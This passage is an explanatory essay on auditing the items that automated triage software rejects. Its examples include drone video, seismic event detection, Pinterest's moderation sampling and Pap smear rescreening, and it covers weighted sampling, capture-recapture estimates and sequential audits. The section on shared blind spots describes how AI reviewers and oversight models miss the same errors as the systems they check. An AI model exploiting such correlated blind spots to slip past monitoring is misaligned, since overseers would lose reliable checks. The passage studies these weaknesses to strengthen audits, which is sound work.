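Re-screening can take even less work when the new software is precise. In *Perspectives of cross correlation in seismic monitoring at the International Data Centre* (2011), an analyst reviewed 40 of the 71 candidate events that waveform matching had found in an aftershock sequence, and built 37 new events from them. The analyst started with the candidates that the most stations had recorded, so the other 31 might have yielded a smaller share of new events.

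Storage costs depend mainly on how far the video is compressed. A million clips are about 8,300 hours of video, which takes up 19 terabytes when compressed to five megabits a second and about 1,700 uncompressed, at the five terabytes per drone per day assumed earlier. If a terabyte costs $20 a month and an analyst $100 an hour (both invented prices), keeping one day's compressed rejects for a month costs about $375, or less than four hours of an analyst's time. Keeping them uncompressed costs about $35,000, or 350 hours. Storing compressed video is therefore cheap compared with viewing it, although compression may blur the faint targets an auditor most wants to find.

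A miss found late is worth less as a target, but it can still expose a fault in the triage software. If the value of locating a truck halves every six hours, a sixteenth is left after a day, while a building site whose value halves every six months still has 89% of its value after a month. If the late find also exposes a fault that causes two misses a day, and engineers therefore fix it 60 days sooner, it prevents 120 further misses. That benefit remains even if the truck has gone, but not if engineers have already replaced the software.

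A missed event can still be worth finding years later, because some questions stay open that long. In *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation*, Kitov, Bobrov and Rozhkov (2021) searched recordings from 2009 to 2016 for small events near North Korea's test site. They found several, including three that occurred 467 days after the 2013 test. The signals resembled known aftershocks of later tests, which suggested that they came from rock collapsing into the cavity rather than from hidden explosions.

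The same search shows that the seriousness of an error depends on the question. In test monitoring, missing one event normally counts as an extremely serious error. But Kitov and colleagues accepted missing some weak aftershocks, because a false event dated before a test would have suggested earlier activity at the site and needed an explanation.

### Sampling by score

If 15 of the 20 missed targets are among the 10,000 highest-scoring rejects, a random sample of about 1,800 clips from that group has a 95% chance of including at least one target, since 1 − 0.05^(1/15) is 0.181. Viewing the sample takes 15 hours, compared with 1,160 hours for a random audit of all the rejects. But even repeated audits of this kind can't find the other five targets, because they sample only from the top 10,000.

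The auditor can give every clip, including the low-scoring ones, some chance of selection and draw high-scoring clips more often. Each target found then counts as 1/*π* towards the estimated total, where *π* is the probability of choosing the clip containing it. CBP and the collider experiments use this method, called inverse-probability weighting.

Suppose the auditor adds 1,800 clips drawn from the other 990,000. Each target found among the top 10,000 counts as about 5.6, and each one found among the rest counts as 550. The estimate is correct on average, but on 99 days out of 100 the second sample contains no target and the estimate averages 15. On the remaining day it is about 565. Even when the second sample contains no target, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1,650 targets among the low-scoring clips. Score-weighted sampling reduces the reviewing needed to count weak signals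 but does little to help find targets that the software doesn't recognise at all.

Pinterest, an image-sharing site, uses this method every day to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes weights that multiply an item's views by its risk score plus a small constant, so that items with very low scores can still enter the sample. In three policy areas, the share of violating items in the sample rose 6- to 11.4-fold. If the risk scores become less accurate, the estimates should become less precise but not biased.

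That holds only if reviewers label the sampled items correctly, because the weights correct only for how the auditor chose the items. Leipus (2026), in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, simulated a similar process in which both software and moderators made mistakes. Targeted sampling made the estimates much less variable, but could add a noticeable bias when error rates or thresholds did not suit the true prevalence.

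Leaving the weights out is worse. CDC's *False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*, a review of cervical screening, found published miss rates from below 1% to 93%. Some studies re-read only selected specimens, and others reported the share of negative readings that were wrong (the elusion rate) instead of the miss rate.

### Two reviewers and the targets neither found

Two reviewers can estimate how many targets they have both missed. Suppose two analysts separately view all 10,000 high-scoring rejects. The first finds 12 targets and the second finds ten. Eight targets are on both lists, so the second analyst found two-thirds of the first one's targets. If the second analyst also found two-thirds of all the targets, there are 15 in total (*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m* = 12 × 10/8). Together the analysts found 14 different targets, so they probably both missed one.

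Ecologists use this formula, the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, to estimate the size of an animal population after catching and marking some of the animals. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives Chapman's variant, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, which yields 14.9 here and still works if the two lists have nothing in common. It also describes how software engineers have used such methods to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies the method to AI agents' actions when every log is incomplete.

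*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which estimates deaths in the Gaza war, lists four assumptions behind the simple formula: the population does not change between the two counts, every member is equally easy to find, the counts are independent, and the records are matched correctly.

Sensor data will usually violate the second assumption. If five of the 15 trucks are under nets where neither analyst can see them, the first might find nine of the remaining ten and the second eight, with seven in common. The formula then gives a total of about ten, which omits the hidden trucks. False finds make the estimate too high instead. If the second analyst in the first example also mistakes four rocks for trucks, the estimate rises from 15 to 21. The estimate also covers only the clips that both analysts viewed.

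Another sensor can sometimes replace the second reviewer. If a ground patrol logs 40 trucks and the software passed clips of 24 of them, estimated recall is 60%. If the patrol stays on main roads, that estimate applies only to trucks on main roads, which are probably easier to detect.

### AI models as cheap reviewers

Viewing time accounts for most of the cost of every check so far, so a cheap machine reviewer could lower that cost. However, *Rescreening Pap smears ineffective, study says*, an undated Relias Media article, reports that PapNet, an early computer system for re-reading smears, was slightly more accurate than people but cost 20 to 30 times as much.

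At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues replaced most human labelling of the daily sample with a language model that also reads images. This cut costs to less than a tenth and delays to about a fifteenth, and the system can label over a million items a day. On a test set that specialists had labelled, the model came within about 3% of human reviewers' accuracy. Pinterest still sends a random part of each day's sample to people, in case the content or the model changes.

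An auditor can correct for a reviewer's errors if the error rates are known. If the reviewer catches a share *r* of real targets and wrongly flags a share *f* of everything else, the true rate is (measured rate − *f*)/(*r* − *f*). This works when targets are fairly common, but they make up only 0.002% of the drone pile. With *r* at 80% and *f* at 1%, the AI reviewer would flag 1.0016% of clips. An auditor who thought *f* was 0.99% would calculate an elusion rate more than seven times the true one.

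In this case, it is better to run the model on all million rejects and have people check the clips it flags. With the same error rates, it would flag about 10,000 clips, including 16 of the 20 targets. People would need 83 hours to view them, or about five hours per miss found, plus the cost of running the model.

Drone video may be harder than Pinterest's images, which people mostly post to be seen. *Deep in the Jungle* (2026) tested an animal detector on video from a West African forest, and it missed about 37% of the chimpanzees that a human annotator spotted. The detector processed each frame on its own, while the annotator could also use the frames before and after.

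### Shared blind spots

An AI reviewer might miss the same clips as the filter, and the audit would then report no problem. Good evidence supports this concern, though most of it comes from text rather than sensor data. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that agreement between two models can't show whether both are right or both are wrong.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) measured the overlap between two AI-text detectors from the same developer. The second detector missed only 4% of the texts that the first had caught, but 36% of those that the first had missed. An AI reviewer with the same miss rates would find about 13 of the 20 missed targets in the drone pile. An auditor who had tested the reviewer only on targets the filter had found would believe its recall was 96%, and would estimate that the pile held 13 or 14 missed targets.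 The auditor therefore needs to test the reviewer on targets the filter is known to have missed, which can be obtained by planting targets.

Buying the reviewer model from another company should help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, but also between accurate models, so buying the two best models may weaken the audit. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with accuracy and suggests that a different architecture may not be enough to reverse it. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proposes giving less weight to agreement between models whose errors usually coincide.

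Human reviewers can catch some items that automated screening misses. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of decisions about which research papers to keep. Of the 316 papers that proved relevant, seven appeared in only one set, and each time it was a set made by people. The comparison could not count relevant papers that were missing from all nine sets.

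People may be worse than software at finding weak signals buried in noise, though they are more likely to notice a strange object. Moore and Russell checked their seismic program against a more complete reference list. The program found 19% of the events and the analysts' list contained 9%, but about half of the program's detections were false. For a truck under a net, a thermal image or a radar track would probably help more than having a person or software look at the same pixels again.

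### Audits that can stop early

If a million rejected clips contain 20 missed targets, an auditor who stops at the first one will watch about 47,600 clips on average, which takes nearly 400 hours. Searching only the 10,000 highest-scoring rejects reduces this to about 625 clips, or five hours.

Stopping whenever the results look convincing normally invalidates a statistical test, because a patient tester will eventually see a lucky streak. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by treating the audit as a series of bets. Suppose testers want to know whether software finds at least 80% of every kind of planted target. They start with one unit of pretend money and bet that it finds only 50% of one kind. Each miss multiplies their money by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and each hit multiplies it by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. After four misses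 and one hit, they have 24.4 units.

If the software meets the 80% standard, the chance that the testers' money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, whichever targets they choose next and whenever they stop. They can therefore start with trucks in the open, move on to trucks in snow when those cause trouble, and stop as soon as they reach 20 units.

In experiments with language models, this method sometimes reached a conclusion after 20 observations. One test involved a system that extracts facts, such as housing problems, from medical notes. The system agreed with people 88% of the time overall but only 58% of the time in its worst category. The automated auditor learned to focus on the weak categories without being given their names.

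An audit can fail the software early, but Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of this kind can reliably pass it before using a preset number of cases. A pass also means little if the auditor is weak, since less flexible audits in their experiments often passed systems that had a real fault.

The method suits planted targets much better than the raw rejected pile. The experiments looked for faults in groups that made up at least 5% of cases. In the drone example, 5% is 50,000 clips, and even if all 20 misses fell in one such group, the software would have sorted 99.96% of it correctly. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) takes a related approach to checking data-set labels, starting with those whose correction would change the final result most.

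### Flagged clips or rejected ones?

Analysts who review rejected clips have less time for the clips the software flagged. Ish and colleagues offer a framework for weighing the two. They sort intelligence software by purpose: judging reports, doing analysis, directing analysts' attention or steering sensors. For software that judges reports or does analysis, the harm from an error depends on how much intelligence contributes to national security, which is very hard to quantify. For software that directs attention, they instead plot the share of useful items found against the share of items reviewed.

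The curve rises at a rate equal to precision until the flagged items run out, then at the elusion rate. In the first section's example those rates are 0.3% and 0.002%, so an analyst then finds 1/150 as many useful items per hour. In one demonstration, reviewing 20% of items found roughly 90% of the useful ones, and finding nearly all of them took twice the work.

The curve strongly supports opening flagged clips first. If analysts can't finish them all, 15 hours spent auditing high-scoring rejects would find about 2.7 targets, while the same time spent on flagged clips would find about 5.4.

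But these averages don't hold near the threshold. A clip that scored just above it is hardly more likely to contain a target than one that scored just below, so an auditor who diverts review hours from the lowest-scoring flagged clips gives up far fewer than 5.4 targets. In the seismic case, Bobrov and colleagues reported that checking the smallest automatic events took at least half of analysts' working time.

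If the audit leads to better software that raises recall from 60% to 62%, analysts gain one target a day and make up for the targets lost to the audit in three days. The gain has to come from better ranking, because a lower threshold would only give analysts more clips when they already can't review them all.

An agency also needs an elusion rate to draw the curve, and analysts' ordinary work doesn't supply one. Ish and colleagues recommend that agencies keep collecting test data and measuring performance after they start using the software.

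Hours available for checks sometimes go unused. According to GAO, a change to CBP's rules reduced the number of mandatory cargo examinations in fiscal 2008. CBP did not examine other shipments instead, and it missed its scanning target that year.

In an emergency, such as an attack, a unit should review the flagged clips first. It can save a random sample of that night's rejected clips and review it a month later. That will be too late to act on any trucks the software missed, but the unit can still estimate how many there were.
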